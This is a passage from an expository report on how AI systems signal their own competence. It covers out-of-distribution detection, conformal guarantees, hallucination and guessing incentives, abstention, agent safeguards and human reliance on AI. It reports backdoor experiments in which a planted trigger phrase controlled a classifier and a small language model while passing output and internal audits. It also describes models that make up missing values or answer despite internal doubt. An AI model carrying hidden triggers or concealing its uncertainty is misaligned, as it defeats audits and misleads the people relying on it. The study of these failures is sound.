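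Density models have a different problem. They score a reading only by how probable it is among familiar cases, but the best decision also depends on how probable it is among unfamiliar ones. Suppose familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and unfamiliar readings follow the same curve centred on 2. A model that describes the familiar readings perfectly flags very low readings as readily as very high ones, although unfamiliar readings are mostly high. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 would flag only high readings and score 0.92.

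The usual improvements only partly help. Plausible models, such as those in an ensemble, disagree less as familiar data accumulates, even if unfamiliar cases remain just as common. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, more training data made a measure of this disagreement worse at detecting unfamiliar cases. They also trained a model with an "anything else" class, using cups and skyscrapers as examples. It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice. Training a network to be uncertain about a wide set of outside images improved detection on most tests, but cut accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images. That loss would outweigh the gain for a hospital that wants its software to keep working after it changes scanners.

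Later work qualifies this argument without overturning it. Balachandran corrected the faulty tests and still found that a classifier with labelled examples could identify unfamiliar cases nearly perfectly, while detectors without such examples could not. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), which tested 21 detectors on 56 models, is more encouraging. Some detectors that used richer features did almost equally well whether or not the model had classified the familiar images correctly, so they were not just detecting doubtful answers. Performance depended on the pairing of model and detector, and some pairings did close to chance, so a detector needs testing with the model it will monitor.

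Theoretical results rule out learning to detect unfamiliar cases reliably in some settings, but not in all. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove that in several settings no algorithm can learn to detect such cases about as well as the best available rule, however much training data it has. They add that some of the conditions behind these proofs may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) explains that perfect detection is impossible when the same input could come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar population, and that learning can fail even when the two don't overlap. In some of the settings where learning is impossible, it becomes possible under a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed vary from problem to problem.

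These results make it implausible that a detector will catch every kind of unfamiliar case, though detectors can still be useful. A hospital can list the changes it expects, such as child patients or a new scanner, and test the detector on examples of each. A good result would support using the detector for those changes but would be little evidence that it can catch others.

### When conformal guarantees lapse

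Conformal prediction's guarantee holds however poor the model is, but only if the cases are exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new case with any calibration case would leave the probabilities of the data unchanged. Without exchangeability, the new patient's misfit is no longer equally likely to take each rank. If new patients are harder to diagnose than the calibration patients, their misfits will tend to rank near the top, and the prediction sets will miss the right diagnosis too often.

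*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) bounds the loss and reduces it by giving some calibration cases less weight. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) restates the result, which in slightly simpler notation is:

P(set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ w̃ᵢdᵢ

The target is 1 − α, and w̃ᵢ is the weight of calibration case i divided by (1 + the sum of all the weights). The distance dᵢ measures how much the probabilities of the data change when case i and the new case are swapped. It ranges from 0 (no change) to 1.

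Suppose a hospital has 50 calibration cases from before it replaced a scanner, each with a distance of 0.3, and 49 from afterwards, each with a distance of 0.02. With equal weights and a 90% target, the guaranteed containment rate drops to 74%. If the older cases get a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, it rises to 85%. But nobody knows the real distances, so the hospital would have to guess which cases to trust, and it must choose the weights in advance. Lowering the weights also has the same effect as having fewer cases. With a 90% target, if the weights add up to less than 9, the set has to include every possible answer. If all the calibration cases date from before the change, no choice of weights will help much.

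Online versions adjust the limit as outcomes arrive. In the usual method with a 90% target, a miss widens the sets nine times as much as a success narrows them, which brings the long-run containment rate back towards 90%. This works for a river forecast that somebody can check the next day, but not for a refused loan, because the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Even when the long-run rate is correct, the sets may miss too often for the first patients after a sudden change.

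Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, measured how the ordinary method deteriorates. They trained a classifier to predict which messages from Telegram war-reporting channels would be widely forwarded, and calibrated it on messages from January 2026. The target containment rate was 90%, but the actual rate fell from 93% in January to 82% in May, while the share of answers that were confident and wrong rose from 2% to 9%. In a test on breast-cancer records, one model's containment rate fell to 64% among the most unusual cases, though a simpler model's stayed at 97%.

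### The separation theorem

Their August 2026 preprint also contains a theorem about faults that no test of outputs on a given set of data can reveal. Imagine two sepsis models with an input field that is 1 when a patient wears a new type of sensor and 0 otherwise. None of the test patients wore one. The first model ignores the field, and the second is identical except that it gives the field a weight W:

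s′(x) = s(x) + W × v(x)

Here s and s′ are the two models' raw scores and v is the sensor field. Because v is 0 for every test patient, both models give each patient the same answer with the same confidence, so their accuracy, calibration, AUROC and containment rates are identical. Once the hospital starts using the sensor, v becomes 1 and the second model's scores shift by W, which can reverse its answers.

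The proof generalises this example to any test that uses only the inputs, correct answers and outputs from that data. Such a test will flag the faulty model exactly as often as the sound one. In a simulation with W = 8, both models were 82% accurate. When Shakhovska and colleagues switched the feature on, the sound model stayed at 82% and the faulty one fell to 41%. A second theorem covers features that are almost always zero, for which the two models' test results differ slightly.

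The preprint concludes that, under the theorem's restrictions, a hospital or bank can't rule out this kind of fault before use if it buys the model as an online service and can't inspect its internals. It suggests audits by the vendor or by outside evaluators with access to the model. However, the theorem concerns only outputs on the test data, so a buyer who can submit invented cases could set the sensor field to 1 and check the output. That is practical for a credit model with 30 named fields, but much less so for images or free text, where the hidden trigger could be almost any pattern or phrase.

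The theorem is an existence proof, and Shakhovska and colleagues don't claim that deployed models typically contain such a feature. Separately, *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) deliberately trained sets of models that had similar accuracy on familiar cases but behaved differently on unfamiliar ones. This is known as underspecification, the subject of *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). This evidence makes the problem more plausible but doesn't show how often it causes serious errors in use.

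The theorem also doesn't show that inspecting a model's internals is enough. In one experiment, Shakhovska and colleagues planted a rare cue in the Telegram training messages so that an attacker could later use it to control the classifier's answers. Accuracy on similarly altered messages improved, while the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%. Their measure of change in how the model weighed its inputs rose from 0.10 to 0.18 but stayed below their limit of 0.20, so the compromised model would have passed.

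The failure was clearer in a small language model. After the model was trained with a planted phrase, the attack worked 99% of the time, compared with 39% without the phrase, but the containment rate hardly changed. Inspecting how the model weighted words in clean messages didn't reveal the fault either, because those messages never contained the phrase. Even an auditor with full access may need some idea of which inputs to try.

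### The competence envelope and its monitor

Shakhovska and colleagues propose checking both a model's outputs and its internals. They define its "competence envelope" as the conditions in which it passes both checks. For the Telegram classifier, they required a containment rate of at least 88% and a change of no more than 0.20 in how it weighed its inputs. They tried five training-set sizes in each of five months. Only four of the 25 combinations passed, all with at least 2,400 training messages and in January or February. The containment rate fell mainly over time. The measure of internal change depended on the amount of training data and was the same in every month, so it did not show that the messages were changing.

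Checking containment requires correct answers, so they also built a monitor that works without them. It combines how much new inputs differ from the original ones, how the model weighs its inputs, and how uncertain its answers are. They tested it on the Telegram messages and on Reddit posts about climate, where the task was to predict which would be popular. They trained each classifier on the first period and used it on later ones without retraining.

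The preprint's headline figure is a 28% cut in errors when the classifier abstains using this monitor. This matches the Reddit test, where the error rate fell from 32.4% to 23.4%, but only when the classifier left half the posts unanswered. When it answered 70% of them, the error rate was 26.9%. On Telegram, answering half the messages cut the error rate from 29.2% to 18.9%. To get a similar reduction, a hospital would need staff for the half of its cases that the classifier left unanswered, and the result may not carry over to medicine.

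It is also unclear how much the monitor adds to ordinary confidence. The preprint doesn't compare it with simply abstaining on the least confident answers, and its table of monitor values lists only the average uncertainty of the classifier's outputs. The evidence that the monitor can warn of decline over time covers only five periods from each source. On Telegram, the monitor peaked in March and then dipped slightly, while the error rate kept rising, from 27.5% to 34.6% in May. The monitor also used inputs from the same period as the errors, so it estimated current rather than future performance.

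A separate experiment gives a better reason to watch the inputs. Shakhovska and colleagues combined two classifiers for Reddit posts, one using the text and the other using data about the author and community, and then corrupted the text. Giving more weight to the more confident classifier produced a 45% error rate, the same as a plain average, because the text classifier still gave confident answers. The error rate fell to 31% when they instead gave less weight to the input that had changed more. On undamaged inputs, however, this method had a higher error rate than the plain average (25.4% versus 22.7%). It also brought no improvement on posts from a Kyiv news channel when the text input failed, because the other data were too weak to replace the text.

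## How language models express doubt and why they guess

The classifiers in the previous sections choose from a fixed list, so each possible answer has its own probability. A large language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter it chooses works like a softmax score, but the probability of a longer answer is only for its exact wording. "Penicillin", "Give penicillin" and "Penicillin is the usual choice" split the probability of a single recommendation, so each can have a low probability even if the model never recommends anything else.

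Comparing repeated answers avoids this problem. A program asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the semantic entropy:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If ten answers all mean the same thing, H is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, H is 1, and if all ten differ in meaning, H is 3.3.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong, so comparing its answers would have shown that it was guessing. Comparing answers works less well when a model repeats its mistakes. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, the same model answered 2 or 3 every time.

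A user can also ask the model how confident it is, in words or as a number. The number may be less precise than it looks. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on whether models can assess their own answers, describes a study in which over 75% of the confidence ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three values. A 0–20 scale gave more informative ratings. Researchers can instead train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) to predict whether the answer is right. Finally, the model can decline to answer.

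Someone using a commercial chatbot in an ordinary chat window sees only text, which may include a refusal, a hedge or a stated percentage. They can also ask again in a new chat and compare the answers. Chat windows don't normally show token probabilities, although some suppliers provide them to software developers. Probes need access to the model's weights, which suppliers of commercial models usually keep private.

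### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom list OpenAI as their employer, trace invented answers to both stages of training. During pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern links a person's name to their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

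Their proof compares writing a true statement with the easier task of recognising one. Any language model can do the second task if a tester counts a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a threshold. On a test set that is half true and half false, the two error rates are related as follows:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in recognising) − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| and |E| are the numbers of acceptable and wrong answers to a question, and δ measures miscalibration. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about half a percentage point. If a model with δ = 0 misjudges 10% of statements, it will write a wrong date at least 19% of the time.

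Calibration here concerns the text a model produces, not its stated confidence. A pretrained model that gives one date a probability of 40% writes that date in 40% of its answers and something else in the rest, so it expresses doubt by guessing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, reached a similar result but didn't cover "I don't know" as an answer. A finished product can still avoid inventing things if it looks up answers in a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know", though it then no longer imitates its training text.

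The second stage, post-training, could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it would otherwise guess. But most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 40% chance of being right therefore earns 0.4 points on average, which gives developers who want high scores a reason to build models that guess. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may still score it below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

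"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its own formula). A guess with a 40% chance of being right then earns 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 points on average, so abstaining, which earns 0, is better. If the chance is exactly 75%, guessing and abstaining earn the same on average. This is Chow's rule in another form, because an abstention scores 1 point less than a right answer and an error scores 4 points less.

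OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Counting only correct answers puts the older model ahead, although it made nearly three times as many errors. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, the older model would score −201 per 100 questions and the newer one −56. A program that always output "I don't know" would score 0, higher than both. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer, though neither model was using a 75% confidence threshold to decide when to answer.

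The theory explains why guessing would persist, but it doesn't measure how much guessing the marking causes. Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper. The two OpenAI models may differ in many ways besides how their training rewarded abstention. Kalai and colleagues reprint charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers. That fits their argument. But according to *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), the people who rate answers during post-training tend to prefer confident ones, which could also explain the change. If that preference is the main cause, new marking schemes would help only if the raters also changed what they reward.

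### Questions that have no answer

Some questions can't be answered as asked. If a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, nobody can work out the dose without the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions lacked information or had a false premise, and others asked about matters of taste, events after the model's training, or things nobody knows. Some were ordinary mathematics and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. The study counted "I don't know", a request for clarification, or a warning about missing information as an abstention.

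Models abstained almost every time on one set of questions with no known answer, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Increasing the size of the Llama 3.1 model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference on average. When models did abstain, they were usually right to do so, so the main problem was that they abstained too rarely.

Reasoning training made this worse. It teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before answering, which fixes some errors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells out "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and reliably finds one D. But when Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the focus of reasoning training. Longer reasoning raised accuracy on answerable problems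 but generally reduced abstention further. The models often made up information missing from the question, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models contain an internal signal that a problem can't be solved, but their answers don't disclose it.

Another of their experiments that bears on the argument about marking tested Tülu 3, a model whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The last stage, which rewards answers that can be verified as correct, made the model abstain less often. This is more direct evidence than the comparison of OpenAI's models because it isolates one stage of training, but it comes from a single family of models.

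A small language model decided which answers counted as abstentions, and it was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample. That sample came from two models without reasoning training, so it may have been less accurate on the reasoning models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 24% figure may not apply to 2026 systems.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Instead of teaching a model when to abstain, developers can train it to state an accurate probability. Suppose the model gives an answer together with a confidence q, and the reward is:

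reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a model has a 40% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.16 when it states 40% and -0.09 when it states 90%. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true chance of being right, so overstating confidence lowers it. Answering every question still increases the model's reward, but the hospital or bank using the model can then set its own confidence threshold for accepting an answer.

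Liu and colleagues report, partly from their own work, that rewarding models for accurate self-assessment consistently improved how well they expressed doubt. Telling a model in its instructions that it is good at judging its own thinking also helped. These studies measured faithfulness, meaning whether the stated confidence matches the model's internal uncertainty. A faithful model can still mislead users if it is overconfident, for example if its internal and stated confidence are both 90% but it is right only half the time.

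Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions a deployer gives a model) made models abstain more often, but they doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty. Training on rewards requires questions with known answers, so, like recalibration, it may not carry over to unfamiliar cases.

### Do models have self-knowledge?

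Metacognition is the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. A language model with this ability would have some access to its own limits, so it might give a useful signal on questions that nobody had tested. The survey by Liu and colleagues finds mixed evidence that models have it. In some small experiments, commercial models separated their right answers from their wrong ones better than people did, for example when predicting American football results. GPT-5 was about as good as people at describing how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision, but GPT-4o was not. But models were generally overconfident and, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had done. In debates that only one side could win, opposing models both reported a high chance of winning.

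*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that models have no metacognition. On this account, a model picks likely continuations of a text and has no beliefs about the world to check them against. The same process produces true and false sentences, so inventing an answer is part of a model's normal operation. Larger models become more fluent but still have no way to evaluate what they write.

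That argument is stronger against the idea that models have beliefs than against the idea that they have useful confidence signals. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and colleagues cite work in which internal activations helped predict whether an answer was true. True and false answers can therefore differ measurably even when the same process produces them. In *Imagining and building wise machines* (2024), Johnson, Karimi and colleagues credit models with simple metacognitive skills, such as sorting mathematics problems by the method needed to solve them, but say that models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance.

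Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure the ability. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, point out that AUROC, the usual measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, also depends on how easy the task is. On an easy task, most errors come from the few borderline cases, where confidence is low. On a hard task, even a judge who used all the available information would often be confident and wrong. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, such a judge, whose self-assessment is perfect, would have an AUROC of about 0.66 on a two-choice task with 69% accuracy, and 0.90 on one with 93% accuracy.

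Their remedy comes from psychology. For a task with two possible answers, A and B, skill is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the model answers B when B is right, and the false-alarm rate is how often it answers B when A is right. The function z converts each rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, and d′ is the difference between the two results. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, d′ is about 2. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal judge would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ shows how much of the available information the ratings reflect, and a ratio of 1 is optimal.

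Servajean and Servajean tested whether GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 could tell if a sentence was positive or negative, if it came from speech or writing, and if a "the" had been deleted from it. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. The ratios measuring how well these ratings used the information each model had ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings were informative but never optimal. AUROC correlated with skill at 0.9, and comparing models by AUROC could reverse the result. Mistral's model had a lower AUROC on speech and writing than DeepSeek's had on positive and negative sentences, but its ratings used the available information better.

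A deployer still needs AUROC to see how many errors a confidence threshold will catch on a given task. The ratio shows whether a low AUROC comes from poor self-assessment or from a hard task. A good AUROC on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that the same model's confidence will reveal errors on difficult ones. The experiment doesn't settle the dispute about self-knowledge, and Servajean and Servajean don't claim that the models truly monitor themselves. They also didn't study answers that models confidently make up, and their two-choice tasks are much simpler than a medical consultation.

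The ratio also depends on how confidence is obtained. Liu and colleagues report ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 for token probabilities in small open models, and about 0.62 to 0.92 for confidence that leading models stated in their answers. The models and tasks differed, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that the stated confidence chatbot users see may be the weaker signal.

### Agents that act in many steps

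Some language models now work as agents that can use other software to edit records, send messages or make payments. A wrong answer in a chat does no harm until someone relies on it, but an agent's error may take effect before anyone sees it, and a sent payment or a deleted record can be hard to recover.

Uncertainty also accumulates over the steps of a task. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and the steps are independent, a ten-step task has a 60% chance of being completed without error, and a twenty-step task 36%. Real steps usually depend on one another. If an agent picks the wrong patient's record at step two, it can carry out every later step correctly and still harm someone. Its confidence in the latest step does not show whether the earlier choice was right. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian add that agents typically leave no record of their assumptions, so a supervisor has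 no obvious point at which to intervene.

Tests of agents also reward guessing. AgentBench checks whether a database ends up in the right state, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that verified it. WebArena limits the number of steps, so an agent that makes extra checks can run out of steps and fail the task. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite a finding that some graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

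One proposal is to pause an agent whenever it lacks something it needs for its next action. If a manager tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus, the agent may not know which Sarah, how much or why, and should ask for exactly those details. If it can't tell whether an earlier payment went through, it should check once, then hand over to a person if the answer is still unclear. If an action would commit the user to something important, the agent should get explicit approval for that action. Each pause leaves a record of what was missing and what happened next.

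The requirements of the action trigger these pauses, not the model's confidence, so the pauses can work even if the model is poor at estimating its own reliability. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven model families, this kind of control blocked 87.5–91% of hazardous actions. Usability on authorised tasks was 75–92%, so the control also hindered some legitimate work. Checking that every field is filled in is not enough, because agents sometimes make up missing values. For example, a payroll system that receives a valid employee number also needs to establish whether the manager supplied it or the agent guessed which Sarah the manager meant.

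## What people do with a warning, or with none

A competence signal helps only if the person who receives it responds well. They may accept a wrong answer that came without a warning, or ignore a correct warning. With a language model, they may also assume that a long, fluent answer is reliable.

### Automation bias

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each scan came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience reduced automation bias but did not remove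 it.

These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so they combine the harm from bad advice with the help from good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below what they achieved without advice. The article adds that people defer more to software when its output is harder to check. This is a problem in unfamiliar cases, where the user may have little else to go on.

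The same thing happens with real software. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, mentions a study of programs that interpret heart tracings. When the programs wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases.

### Alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms may start to ignore true ones too, a problem called alarm fatigue. Independent researchers found that 88 of every 100 alerts from Epic's sepsis model were false. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check an alert (an invented figure), she spends about 83 minutes for every real case she finds. If she has time to check only half of 100 alerts and can't tell which are real, she will miss about six of the 12 patients with sepsis, although the system warned her about all 12.

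The pause in Epic alerts at the University of Michigan shows that alarms can overload staff, but it does not show whether the nurses had begun to ignore true ones. The form of alarms may matter as well as their number. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a bowel examination. Some doctors found its alert sound especially disturbing but did not mind the box it drew around a suspected polyp. False markings could still be tiring.

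People may also come to ignore an AI system's warnings about its own reliability. A stricter confidence threshold flags more correct answers along with wrong ones, and if most flagged answers turn out to be correct, users have a reason to stop checking them.

### Fluency read as confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can tell from the text alone whether a language model's answer is right. They recruited 301 people online and showed each one 40 questions, with a model's answer and explanation for each. The participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers separately computed the model's confidence from its token probabilities, and chose questions on which this confidence ranged from low to high.

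The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. On multiple-choice questions, they also overestimated the models' accuracy. The models' confidence therefore contained useful information about their reliability that was missing from their explanations.

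In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were less confident in an answer that began with "I am not sure". They were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which were right. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a statement of how sure it was.

Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. With these, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because most of them didn't know the subject. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people rejected a model's answer, their own answer was right 33% of the time, while the model's had been right on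 39% of the same questions. A warning can lead someone to doubt an answer without giving them a better one, so it is most useful to a reader who knows the subject or can ask someone who does.

The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all much weaker than those of 2026. People may still trust longer explanations more, but the gap between how reliable a model's answers are and how reliable its users think they are could now be larger or smaller.

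### People and AI together

If people follow bad advice and overlook good warnings, a person with an AI system may do worse than the system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The difference is in Hedges' g, the gap between two average results divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI alone was better.

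Most of that research used older kinds of AI, but the pattern is similar for generative AI, which includes language models. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most of the experiments did not test the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong.

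Adding AI will probably help a hospital whose doctors would otherwise work alone. But if the hospital could safely leave a task to software that outperforms its doctors, having a doctor review every answer may make the results worse. These findings are averages over very different tasks, and results varied widely between experiments.

Physicians can leave much of an AI's good advice unused. In a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those with access to a language model scored 76% on written cases, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Later results are somewhat better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a trial in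 which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance, and other work suggesting larger gains when physicians are trained to use AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit.

Radiologists can also go wrong by giving AI too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, information about the patient that the AI lacked, or both. The patient information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as statistically independent of their own reading, even though the two overlapped.

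An invented example shows how these mistakes combine. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of having a disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that multiplies the odds by four, raising the probability to 31%. The AI output also favours the disease. If the output reflects something she has not seen and should multiply the odds by four again, the probability should be 64%. If it reflects only the same shadow, the probability should stay at 31%. A radiologist who always treats the output as new evidence, but only doubles the odds for it, arrives at 47% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

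Telling radiologists to trust AI more would correct the first case but make the second worse. They would also need to know what the AI based its output on, which a percentage doesn't show. Explanations might help, and in *AutoAnalysis*, the experiments where the AI explained its output showed larger gains over people working alone. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

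### Learning to defer

Dividing cases this way requires a rule for who gets which. A confidence threshold refers the cases on which the software is least sure, whether or not a person would do better on them. Learning to defer instead uses records of how both the software and people performed on past cases. Ignoring costs, the rule is to refer a case x to a person when:

P(person is right | x) > P(software is right | x)

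Suppose the software has a well-calibrated confidence of 70% on each of two chest X-rays. Radiologists correctly read 90% of X-rays like the first, but only 60% of those like the second. A threshold of 80% would refer both to a radiologist, while the rule above would refer only the first.

Google DeepMind (2023) developed a simple version called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). It learns from an existing AI model's confidence score for each past case, the clinicians' opinion, and the true diagnosis. CoDoC estimates the range of scores in which the clinicians were more accurate than the model, and refers new cases in that range to them. It doesn't need the images, so a hospital can add it to a model it bought. But because it uses only the score, it would treat the two X-rays in the example alike.

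In a test on British breast-screening data, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with an arbitrator, missed no more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by two-thirds. The test used past cases, for which the clinicians' opinions were already on file, so it could not show how clinicians would perform if they saw only the cases that the software passed on. The galaxy experiment by Pesenti and colleagues suggests that such a change in the mix of cases can matter. A deferral rule compares the abilities of particular people and software on particular cases, so it can also go out of date when the hospital changes its staff, scanners or AI model.

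Later evidence gives the general approach some support. In *AutoAnalysis*, experiments that gave people and AI different parts of a task had better results than other experiments, whether the combination was compared with people alone or with whichever of the two did better alone. That comparison between experiments was exploratory, and they may have differed in other ways. Screening programmes have also tried live systems that refer uncertain mammograms to radiologists (see the section on medical diagnosis).

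### When a partial signal does harm

Even a correct warning can make the overall result worse if people check unflagged cases less carefully. In a hypothetical example, a system makes 50 errors and flags 20 of them. Reviewers correct 80% of the flagged errors (16) but only 10% of the other 30 (3), for a total of 19. Without flags, they would have checked every case with the same care and corrected 40% of the errors, or 20.

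Small changes in these numbers would reverse the result. If the reviewers caught 14% of the unflagged errors instead of 10%, or if the system flagged 22 errors instead of 20, the flags would do slightly more good than harm. A hospital therefore needs to measure how many errors its reviewers catch with and without the flagging system, in unflagged cases as well as flagged ones. If it measured only the flagged cases, it would see reviewers catching 80% of errors instead of 40% and conclude that the flags were a clear success.

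The missed errors may also be the worst ones, because a confidence threshold does not flag confident mistakes like those in the skin-lesion study. The reviewer who lets such an error through may get the blame, as a later section discusses.

Experiments suggest that people search less carefully when they expect help. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite one in which doctors' eyes moved less during a bowel examination when software was also looking for polyps. In another, doctors reading mammograms became significantly worse at detecting cancer when they expected AI support. Neither result shows how often partial warnings do more harm than good in practice.

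### Loss of skill in the fallback person

Referring difficult cases to people also assumes that they can still handle them, but they may get too little practice if software takes over most of the routine work. Budzyń and colleagues looked for a loss of skill among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. Examinations were then done with or without the software, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

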